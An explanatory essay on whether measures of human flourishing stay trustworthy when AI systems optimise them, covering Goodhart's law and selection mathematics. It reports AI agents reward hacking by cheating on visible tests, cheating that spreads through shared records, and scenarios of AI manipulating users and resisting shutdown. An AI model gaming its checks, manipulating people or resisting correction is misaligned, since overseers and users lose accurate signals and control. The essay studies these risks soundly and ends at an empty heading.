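# Could measures of human flourishing be trusted in a world shaped by AI?

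## What does it mean to trust a measure of how well people are living?

People judge how a society is doing partly by numbers. Some measure outcomes, such as how long people live or how much they earn, and others come from surveys in which people rate their own lives. For a long time mainly psychologists used these ratings, but in 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that official statisticians collect them too. By 2023 close to 90% of the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, gathered data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Over half included such ratings in national well-being programmes, and some governments consult them when they draw up budgets.

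All these numbers stand in for flourishing, which here means a life, or a whole society's lives, going well in the full sense, whatever the correct account of that may be. Philosophers have several conflicting accounts. A flourishing metric is any number people use to judge whether lives are going well, from a survey score to a death rate. Every such metric is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what people really want to know. These metrics can't be tested the way a shopkeeper tests a scale with a known weight, because nobody has a known quantity of flourishing to measure, so trust in them has to rest on less direct grounds.

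### The main families of measure

The best-known ranking of countries by happiness, in the yearly World Happiness Report, depends on a single question. The polling company Gallup asks around 1,000 people a year in each country to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they stand on. Researchers call this question the Cantril ladder and the answer a life evaluation. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, averaged three years of answers and ranked 147 countries. Finland came first with 7.764 and Afghanistan last with 1.446.

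The life satisfaction question is similar. It asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People also answer it from 0 to 10, but the two questions are not quite interchangeable. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared them among 197,036 people in 22 countries. In every country, life satisfaction correlated more closely than the ladder did with people's average answers about their health, relationships, sense of purpose and so on. The ladder's imagery may be the reason. Earlier qualitative research cited in the paper found that people answering the ladder question think mainly of money and social status.

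Surveys also ask about feelings. Gallup asks people whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting yesterday, and whether they felt worry, sadness or anger during much of the day. Feelings and life evaluations can move in different directions. Helliwell and colleagues found significant gains on the ladder in 79 of the 136 countries they could follow from 2006–2010 to 2023–2025, yet negative emotions became more common in every region. The OECD adds a third component, eudaimonia, roughly the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile. Subjective well-being is the usual term for people's own reports of how satisfied they are or how they feel.

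Some researchers, dissatisfied with single questions, have turned to longer lists. The largest such effort is the Global Flourishing Study, which set out to question the same people every year for five years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, reported its first wave, which covered 202,898 people in 22 countries on all six populated continents. Its main index has twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Respondents rate, for example, their mental health and how well they understand their purpose in life. They also rate their own character by saying whether they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. For financial security, they report how often they worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing.

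These twelve questions cover much more than the ladder does, but VanderWeele and colleagues still say that no assessment will ever capture flourishing in full. The answers are also less varied than they look, because the same person gives all of them, including those on health and money, in the same interview. Anything that influences one answer can influence the rest.

The choice of measure matters even when nobody is cheating. Without the financial questions, Indonesia had the highest score in the Global Flourishing Study, at 8.47, and Egypt scored 7.63. On the ladder, Indonesia ranks 87th in the world and Egypt ranks 139th, with a score of 3.862. A national habit of picking high numbers would raise a country's scores on both measures, so it can't fully explain the difference. People seem to be reporting on different things when they answer the two sets of questions.

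The last family consists of outcomes that can be measured without asking anyone's opinion, such as income, years of schooling, death rates and life expectancy. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years newborns would live if today's death rates at each age never changed. The WHO estimates in *World Health Statistics 2026* that global life expectancy in 2023 was still slightly below its level in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Such figures do not depend on anyone's mood, but people can live long lives and still be miserable.

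### Four places where a measure can go wrong

A survey score is the result of several steps. Something happens in the world, it affects a person, the person answers a survey, and somebody combines many answers into a published figure. The connection between any two of these steps can fail.

A measure may mislead because a real change raises the number without helping anyone much. A government could raise survey scores by sending out a small bonus in the week of the interviews. If unhappy residents emigrate, the average rises even though no one who stays is better off. Hospitals can raise life expectancy a little by keeping dying patients alive on machines for longer than the patients wanted.

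At the second point, the person changes while their circumstances stay the same. Odermatt and Stutzer (2018), in *Subjective Well-Being and Public Policy*, note that a change in scores over time is informative only if people keep stable standards. Someone who rated their life a 6 and has since learned to expect less may now rate the same life an 8. They may really feel better about it, or they may feel the same and only describe it differently. Odermatt and Stutzer consider it partly unresolved which of these explains the recovery in scores after a misfortune.

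A person can hold one view of their life and report another. Odermatt and Stutzer give the example of accident victims, who would have a reason to claim that they adapt slowly if their compensation depended on it. Answers can also be distorted without outright lying. The OECD reports that people give higher ratings over the phone than face to face, and that several studies find lower ratings in web surveys. It also advises survey designers to put questions about well-being near the start, before questions on income, politics or discrimination can affect respondents' mood.

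Last, the record can fail, because data can be selected, altered or withheld after people have given their answers. This can happen without bad intent. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later waves of the Global Flourishing Study, by which time mainland China had joined and the starting sample was 207,919 people. Only 62.0% took part in the second wave and 53.6% in the third. Those who missed the second wave had averaged 7.06 at the start, against 7.16 for those who remained and 7.12 for the whole group. An analyst who mistakenly compared the whole group's starting average with that of the people who remained would find a rise of 0.04, even if no one's life had changed. The effect is tiny, and the researchers adjust their weights to correct for dropout, but it arose by accident in a study whose staff contacted people up to ten times to keep them in.

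Records of deaths are less complete. Of the roughly 61 million deaths in 2023, the WHO received a cause for about 21 million, and the cause was specific enough to be useful for only about 12 million. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but an estimated 22.1 million more people died than expected over that period. The gap grew as testing declined, so reported COVID-19 deaths fell partly because countries were testing less.

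Distinguishing the four problems matters because they call for different remedies. Anonymous questionnaires help people who are afraid to answer honestly, but not people whose standards someone has lowered, because they are already answering honestly. An audit of the statistical office would catch altered data but miss everything that went wrong earlier.

### Trust as a ratio of probabilities

None of these measures is exact, but a measure doesn't need to be exact for us to trust it. A good reading does need to be more likely when things are going well than when they are not, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is.

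Suppose an observer thinks it as likely as not that life in some country has improved. If life has improved, the chance of a high score is 0.8. If it has not, the chance is 0.1, because surveys sometimes err. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, which is 8. A high score arrives. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that life has improved becomes

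(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

That measure is useful, but an optimiser, meaning any person, institution or machine that searches for ways to raise the score, may be able to produce a high score whether or not life improves. The chance of a high score is then 0.8 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the probability that life has improved, given a high score, is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, the same as before the survey.

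The measure became less trustworthy because the chance of a high score when life is not better rose, while the chance of a high score when life is better stayed at 0.8. A measure can therefore keep responding to real improvements and still be useless as evidence. This is one way to understand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link to what it measured once someone pursues it as a target.

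Merely suspecting such an optimiser also makes the score weaker evidence. If the observer gives even odds that one is at work, the chance of a high score without improvement is halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45, and the probability that lives have improved, given a high score, is 0.64. A government that had made people's lives better would have trouble proving it with this score.

The values 0.8 and 0.1 are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. But there is decent evidence that the ratio for the ladder has so far been well above 1. Helliwell and colleagues find that six factors, including income, healthy life expectancy and having someone to count on, account for more than three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores across countries and years. Scores have fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010 in eight countries, including Afghanistan, Lebanon and Yemen. Most of the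 eight are in or near zones of major conflict, where an accurate measure should fall. But a measure's likelihood ratio depends on the circumstances, and this evidence comes from a period in which few parties had the means to change a whole nation's answers.

### An imagined country

AI is changing those circumstances. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes human flourishing as a technical target for such systems. Its team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Americans use chatbots to work out their own diagnoses and learn more about lab results, and nearly all who consult them about health find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). In an October 2026 poll, more than half of British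 adults who had taken personal or relationship questions to AI found it more helpful than friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*). Governments are also handing work to AI. Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out public services through a chat window (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026, *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*). The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its federal government's operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a French digest of another outlet's story. Citizens, in turn, use AI to make requests of government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted surges in requests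 to public bodies.

Now imagine a country where AI systems run the clinics, schools and benefits programs, advise most residents every day, and help the statistical office. Over five years, average life satisfaction rises from 6.5 to 8.0.

That would be an astonishing result. The nearest real comparison uses the ladder, a slightly different question, on which only 21 of 136 countries have gained a point or more since 2006–2010. Togo, the lowest-ranked country in 2013, needed thirteen years to gain almost 1.4, and Finland itself is below 8. The rarity of such a rise is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the figure is false, since no country has had services like these before. At least five explanations are open:

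1. Life is much better. Doctors catch illness sooner, money worries have shrunk, and people have more time for each other.
2. The services have found things that raise the score and do little else, such as well-timed payments or help for discontented people who want to leave.
3. The AI advisers have changed the residents, who now expect less, or hear less about how people live elsewhere.
4. Residents suspect that the system deciding their benefits also reads their survey answers, and they say 9 to be safe.
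5. The figure is wrong, because the software that compiles it stopped chasing people who dropped out, or switched from web forms to phone calls, or altered the data.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and half a point of the 1.5-point rise could be real progress. The score alone cannot show which are true, because each of the five would produce it. A second survey by a foreign polling firm would help distinguish some of them. If the statistical office's figure were false and nothing else had changed, the firm would get about 6.5. If fear had shaped the answers, and residents trusted the firm to keep theirs secret, its result would also be below 8.0. If the advisers had changed what people expect from life, the firm would get 8.0, the same as if life had really improved.

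## Why does pursuing a measure spoil it, and does more capable pursuit spoil it more?

The AI systems in the imagined country may have been trying to raise the satisfaction score, and trying to raise a score can change what it indicates. Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. Three of their warnings are now often called Goodhart's law, although they are separate claims and rest on different grounds.

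### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks began to set targets for the money supply. A central bank can't set inflation directly, so each chose as its target the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that. But Goodhart recalls in his short account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that he was struck by how the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the very measures that banks had chosen as targets.

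Britain's preferred measure of money included interest-bearing deposits. After new rules encouraged banks to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The measure grew far faster than incomes. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the new competition. A narrower measure of money continued to behave normally.

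At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. He writes that this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops "tend" and turns an observation about central banks into a rule about all measures.

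The American economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion by deduction. His *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argues that people's decisions depend on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they expect, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. In one of his models, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Records from a period of steady average inflation would show output and inflation rising together. But a government that then kept inflation permanently higher would gain no output, because businesses would come to expect it, so the relationship would fail without anyone cheating. Lucas also thought that economists could forecast people's responses to a rule that everyone knew and understood, so governments that want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

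The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. This made the scores uninformative and the teaching worse. In Chicago, vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet Campbell thought people were right to trust the census more. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly any political decision had until then depended on the census.

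These warnings imply different dangers for measures of well-being. Lucas's applies even if everyone is honest, since people who learn to expect a yearly bonus may stop being pleased by it. Campbell's grows as more depends on the measure, which matters to any government that makes happiness a policy goal. Goodhart's involves the authorities themselves, who want to show that they met the target they set and so may not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

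### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

The most widely used classification of the mechanisms comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four.

The mildest kind is regressional. Suppose a minister funds the ten local programmes, out of a thousand, whose users report the highest satisfaction. Some of the ten are excellent and others were lucky in who answered the survey. On average they are worse than their scores suggest, though still better than most of the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, compares this with choosing basketball players by height alone. It says this kind seems the easiest to beat, because people can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

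Extremal failure happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Among people living ordinary lives, those who worry less are probably doing better. A drug that abolished worry would produce a record score, but in a population unlike any that researchers have studied, and those people might also stop worrying about real dangers. This failure is harder to foresee because the relationship between the measure and flourishing can hold throughout the observed range and then suddenly fail beyond it.

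In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Suppose choir members flourish more than other people, mainly because healthy and sociable people join choirs. Choir membership would then be a decent indicator of flourishing, but a government that enrolled everyone in a choir would ruin the indicator without making anyone healthier.

Adversarial failure requires someone with their own aims. A clinic whose budget depends on patients' ratings could give the questionnaire only to people who have just had good news. An AI adviser whose developers reward it for satisfied users could teach those users to expect less from life.

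*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, objects that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what Goodhart meant, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The second objection is somewhat persuasive here, because the clinic and the adviser both count as adversarial, but an audit of who received the questionnaire would catch only the clinic.

### What happens when someone selects for high scores

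Some of this can be made exact. Suppose a government is choosing among a great many possible policies. Each has a true benefit G and a score M, and the score is the benefit plus an error e:

M = G + e

Let G and e be independent, each following a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If a policy scores m, what benefit should the government expect? G and e play identical parts in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of it:

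E[G | M = m] = m/2

A policy that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2. The score exaggerates, but higher scores still mean better policies, without limit.

The reassuring result depends on how rare large errors are. A score of 4 might come from a benefit of 2 and an error of 2, or from a benefit of 0 and an error of 4. Under normal distributions, the first combination is about 55 times as likely as the second, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. Extreme values are far less rare in distributions with heavier tails. If the error has a heavy tail and the benefit does not, an extremely high score is usually due to a very large error.

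El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases, assuming in most of them that the error is independent of the goal. One can be followed with actual numbers. Let the benefit be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let every error be at least 0.1, and let the chance that it exceeds any larger value x be (0.1/x)⁴, which is a power law, a standard kind of heavy tail. Across all policies, the correlation between score and benefit is then 0.99, so the measure looks superb. For any minimum score m of 1.1 or more, the average benefit of the policies that reach it is

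E[G | M ≥ m] = m − 1.5 × [(m−1)⁻² − m⁻²] / [(m−1)⁻³ − m⁻³]

| Minimum score | Policies that reach it | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 in 4 million | 0.57 |

Choosing from the best-scoring thirtieth nearly doubles the benefit. A search about a thousand times more thorough, which requires a score of 2, loses more than half of that gain. At still higher scores, the average benefit falls back towards 0.50, which is what the government would get by choosing at random. In this example, pursuing the measure more capably spoils it more, and nobody could have predicted this from the high initial correlation.

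The result depends on how the error is distributed. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, which has a thinner tail than a power law, the average benefit stays at 0.90 however far above 1 the government sets the bar, so further effort is wasted but does no harm. If benefits and errors both follow power laws but the benefits have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and benefit among top scorers approaches 1, so searching harder makes the measure more reliable.

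The terms for these outcomes mean different things in different papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation between score and goal among top scorers falls to about zero, and strong when it turns negative, as it does in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, instead classify the effect by what happens to the goal. It is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still rises towards its maximum, weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and strong if the goal sinks to its minimum. By these definitions, the case in the table is only weak.

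Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error does, the outcome is benign whatever the covariance between them. The condition about variance matters. With covariance c, the expected benefit is

E[G | M = m] = m × (Var G + c) / (Var G + Var e + 2c)

If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the result is −m/4, so higher scores mean worse policies. But that measure was misleading before anyone pursued it, so pursuit didn't cause the problem.

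In their strong case, the errors have a heavy tail, and large errors go with small benefits. In one version, the average benefit is 1 before any selection but roughly 1/m² among policies that score above some high m, which is 0.0025 when m is 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an even worse example, in which the errors average zero at every level of the goal but have the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. As the required score rises, the expected benefit falls without limit. Similarly, the governments that make people most miserable may also be the ones that can frighten them into giving the highest ratings.

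Influencing people can create such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms serving an imaginary user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The goal was how well the recommendations matched the user's tastes over 100 rounds. The measure was the same except that it underestimated the drift, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best algorithm available would have scored 56,539 on the goal. The model is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but a designer could easily make the mistake of underestimating the drift.

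### When part of the goal goes unmeasured

A measure can also fail because it leaves something out, even if it contains no error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved results about AI systems whose designers specify only some of the things people care about. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), their work formalises the idea that such omissions can be catastrophic once the system uses its resources optimally.

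A toy case shows why full use of resources matters. A society has ten units of effort to divide between health and friendship. The value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units do the most good. An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. Suppose the official measure covers only health. If an official moves one unit from friendship to health, total value falls only slightly, to 4.45. If the official moves all five, measured value rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but total value falls from 4.47 to 3.16 because no effort goes to friendship.

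Friendship suffers because it competes with health for the same ten units of effort. If some of that effort had been going to waste, the official could have improved health without harming friendship, which may be why a new target often seems to work well at first. Once no wasted effort is left, further gains in health take effort away from friendship. A longer list of questions, such as the Global Flourishing Study's, leaves less out, but a capable optimiser can still sacrifice whatever is missing from it. Paul Christiano has extended that idea to a whole civilisation whose indicators all improve.

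### What AI systems do with faulty measures

AI researchers can observe some of these effects directly, because they can build both the measure and the goal. Developers train language models partly with reward models, programs that score answers in place of a human judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) treated one reward model as the "gold" standard, trained other models to imitate it and then optimised against the imitations. The gold score rose at first, then fell with further optimisation. This could happen, for example, if good answers tend to be long because they are informative. An imitation may then learn to reward length, and optimising against it would produce answers that are longer but no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the scoring on purpose.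 They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

AI systems can now score well on a test without doing what its designers wanted the test to capture, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most extensive recent experiments on how it starts and spreads. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

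Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so there was nobody to imitate. Vaid attributed the difference to a sentence telling only the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it. This is close to a pure demonstration of Goodhart's law, because the test and the rule against cheating stayed the same, and the only change was that the agents learned that the test decided the outcome.

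Cheating then spread. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated, presumably in part because the record showed them how. An honest teammate's warning cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated despite the warning once the record labelled it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

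Vaid's comparisons between models suggest that more capable systems don't necessarily cheat more. When the record included one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in the experiments, never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Which models cheat most may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. More capable systems could spoil a measure more, but training seems to have a lot to do with whether they try.

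These results have limits. One model supplied about four-fifths of the agents, every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid could also count the cheats because programming problems have right answers to compare with. If AI systems in clinics and benefits offices learned from one another's records which shortcuts raise satisfaction scores, there would be no right answer to check those shortcuts against.

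### Is failure inevitable?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) presents the strongest version of the pessimistic view. It starts from facts that few machine-learning researchers dispute. Training uses limited data, computing power and model size, so no trained model perfectly meets its objective, and the objective is itself an imperfect statement of what its designers want. What the model pursues will therefore always differ from what they want, and nobody can describe the difference well enough to show that it is harmless. The paper concludes that under strong optimisation the worst outcome, in which more pursuit means less of what people want, is plausibly the default. Because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, it argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

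The last part of this argument is the most convincing. In the table above, a government could not have told from its own scores that 1.1 was about the right place to stop. The step to a default is weaker, because not knowing whether errors have heavy tails is different from knowing that they do, and harder pursuit keeps helping in whole families of cases that the mathematics covers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do give a reason for pessimism, that feedback between an algorithm and the people it influences may produce power laws. But no one has measured how the errors in well-being scores are distributed at the extremes.

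Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, takes the middle position that some forms of the problem are unavoidable. The regressional form must be one of them, because the top scorers on an imperfect measure will always include some who were lucky. Their scores are therefore exaggerated, but still far from useless.

Some statistical regularities survive when policymakers act on them. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), a blog post on economics, offers hand-washing as a counterexample to Goodhart's original wording. People who washed their hands more had fewer infectious diseases, and the relationship did not collapse when governments set out to make everyone wash their hands. Hand-washing prevents disease, so increasing real hand-washing also reduces infections. The number of hand-washing certificates that restaurants display would be a much less durable target. The economist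 Scott Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, reads the law as applying only to intermediate targets, such as the money supply, and not to what policymakers ultimately want. This is less reassuring for flourishing, because every available measure of it is an intermediate target, though some are closer than others to what people ultimately want. Staying alive is part of what most people want, whereas a high answer to a survey question is valuable only for what it indicates.

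The theorems are also hard to apply to a whole society. They describe someone choosing from a fixed set of options, but a government with capable AI can invent new ones, including some that nobody would think of except to raise the score, so the results could be worse than the formulas imply. The results could also be better, because the formulas leave out citizens who complain and officials who notice a problem and replace the measure. Finally, the formulas treat the goal as a single number, when a policy may help most people and ruin a few.

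The theorems concern scores that can rise without limit, whereas a survey scale may stop at 10. Near the top of such a scale, the value of a score as evidence depends on whether it is easier to raise the average by improving lives or by influencing answers. Improving lives presumably gets harder as the average rises, since even in a very well-run country people fall ill, lose those they love and quarrel with their families. Influencing answers may not get harder in the same way. If it doesn't, a national average of 9.5 would be weaker evidence of flourishing than an average of 8.

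## Could every indicator improve while people lose control of their future?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a whole society could come to pursue the wrong numbers and lose control of its future while those numbers improved. Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This scenario requires only machines that are very good at raising scores, not AI systems that seek power for themselves, which the essay also discusses.

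### How a society comes to run on proxies

The argument starts with someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. They can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to search for a message that will work. Trial and error is enough here because success is easy to measure. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because it may take decades to learn whether his choice led to the kind of society he wants. A helper can't test different advice and check the results, so they have to understand the question.

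Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

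Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. A police chief can show the mayor a graph of reported burglaries, but not of burglaries prevented. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we pursue measurable goals and how well we pursue others, because it can try far more strategies than any police department could and keep whatever scores well. For now, people also influence the future by discussing what they want and arguing for it. Christiano expects that kind of reasoning to lose influence to reasoning improved by trial and error.

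People would give AI systems proxies for what they want. At first this would work. Companies told to make profits would make things that customers want, and police forces told to reduce complaints would make the streets safer. Later, companies would find it more profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and police would find it easier to suppress complaints and hide their failures. Advisers would persuade investors who wanted to do good with their money that they had done so, even when they hadn't.

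People would notice some of this, improve the proxies and ban particular tricks. But Christiano thinks this work would become too complicated for them, so they would hand it to AI systems, which would need their own measure of success. A country that stopped to think would fall behind its rivals, and looking prosperous is itself an easily measured goal. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. In a discussion below the essay, Christiano adds that videos of this world would still look fine to viewers, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for them to follow.

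All of this depends on people failing to build AI systems that try to do what people intend. In 2019, Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The computed diet

Sceptics of this scenario argue that people try a powerful new method on everything, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. They add that computers have not made anyone forget about love or justice. The mathematician George Dantzig provides a good example. In the late 1940s he invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best combination of many quantities within fixed limits. He later used it to plan his own meals and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer chose. Its first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After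 several more attempts he settled for an ordinary, sensible diet.

The story is reassuring about mistakes that people can see. Dantzig read the plan before dinner, and anyone can tell that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake without a theory of nutrition. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Donald Hobson imagines an AI system that cuts reported crime by making the report form longer. People would soon notice, and Hobson expects them to correct the system many times before it finds a trick they can't detect, which he finds fairly comforting. But corrections remove only the tricks that people can see, so after enough corrections the tricks still in use would be those that nobody can see.

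Another objection is the lack of evidence. Companies were using machine learning widely by the end of the 2010s, so its critics should have been able to point to early signs of the drift. One reply is that AI then ran only a tiny part of the economy, while the scenario concerns a time when it runs most of it. Evidence of the mechanism has since grown. Vaid's cheating agents behaved as Christiano would expect, though they don't show that any society is drifting. A deeper difficulty is that excellent indicators can't count against a theory that predicts them, so its supporters have to name something else that would. They could, for example, predict a growing gap between official figures and what people inside the institutions say in private, and accept that they were wrong if no gap appeared.

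A reader could also fairly ask why ease of measurement should matter more than the other weaknesses of machine learning. In 2019 AI systems also needed huge amounts of data and were poor at working out causes, and someone could have written an equally gloomy essay about either weakness. The best answer is that those weaknesses may fade as the systems improve, whereas a system that learns by trial and error always needs results that can be scored. That answer holds only as long as developers can't train systems to pursue what people mean, as Christiano assumes.

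### Five ways to get stuck

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why a society that had drifted this far might not turn back.

Clarke first describes collective-action problems, using the example of a police department that relies on cheap predictive software even though it is biased against people of colour. A chief who dropped the software would probably have to report more crime on the same budget, and might be replaced by someone who kept using the software. Clarke then describes regulatory capture, in which those who profit from the systems influence the people meant to regulate them. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted new rules on data and misinformation.

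Dependence on a technology makes it hard to give up. If researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, Clarke expects that some people would try to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would switch the power off. AI would be even harder to give up, because once machines had replaced most doctors and lawyers, countries would close most of their medical and law schools, and after a generation few people could take the work back.

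The AI systems might also oppose the attempt, since switching off whatever raises a score usually lowers the score. Their methods would depend on how general they are. A police system judged on today's complaints might quietly give better protection to people who don't complain. A system with broader abilities and longer-term aims could divide its opponents or cut the funding for research into better goals.

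The remaining mechanism, ambiguity, depends directly on flourishing metrics. Clarke argues that reported safety, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP would all look great because the systems pursue them. People who think life is fine would have graphs to support their view, while those who disagree might have only a vague sense that the world is not as good as it could be.

If indicators are about as likely to be excellent when people are losing control as when they aren't, excellent indicators shouldn't settle whether people are losing control. But parliaments and newspapers rarely reason this way, and people with figures usually win arguments against people without them. The optimists would also be partly right, since Christiano expects people to really get richer for a while. Disagreement then makes the collective-action problem worse, because governments won't make large sacrifices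 to stop a harm whose existence they dispute.

Even when people know that a measure has been manipulated, they may be unable to tell whether using it did more good than harm. In US police departments, a system called CompStat tracked crime and police activity, and its figures influenced officers' pay and promotion. Officers responded by under-reporting crime. One year, according to Clarke, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the true fall was about 40%. That is still a large fall, but it may have come from other successful measures that police forces introduced at the same time. Clarke thinks the pressure on officers may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, though no crime figure could prove it.

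Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. No tribe could safely refuse to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and by 1872 they had much of the control over its future. Anyone measuring Māori living standards in the early years would probably have found an improvement. The parallel has limits, since an empire backed the settlers and they wanted the land. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive.

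Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, doubts that a society could stay in this state of partial control for long. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the manipulation, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed that the stage when things look fine might be brief, but he thought it was the last one in which people could still act.

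### When the numbers are true

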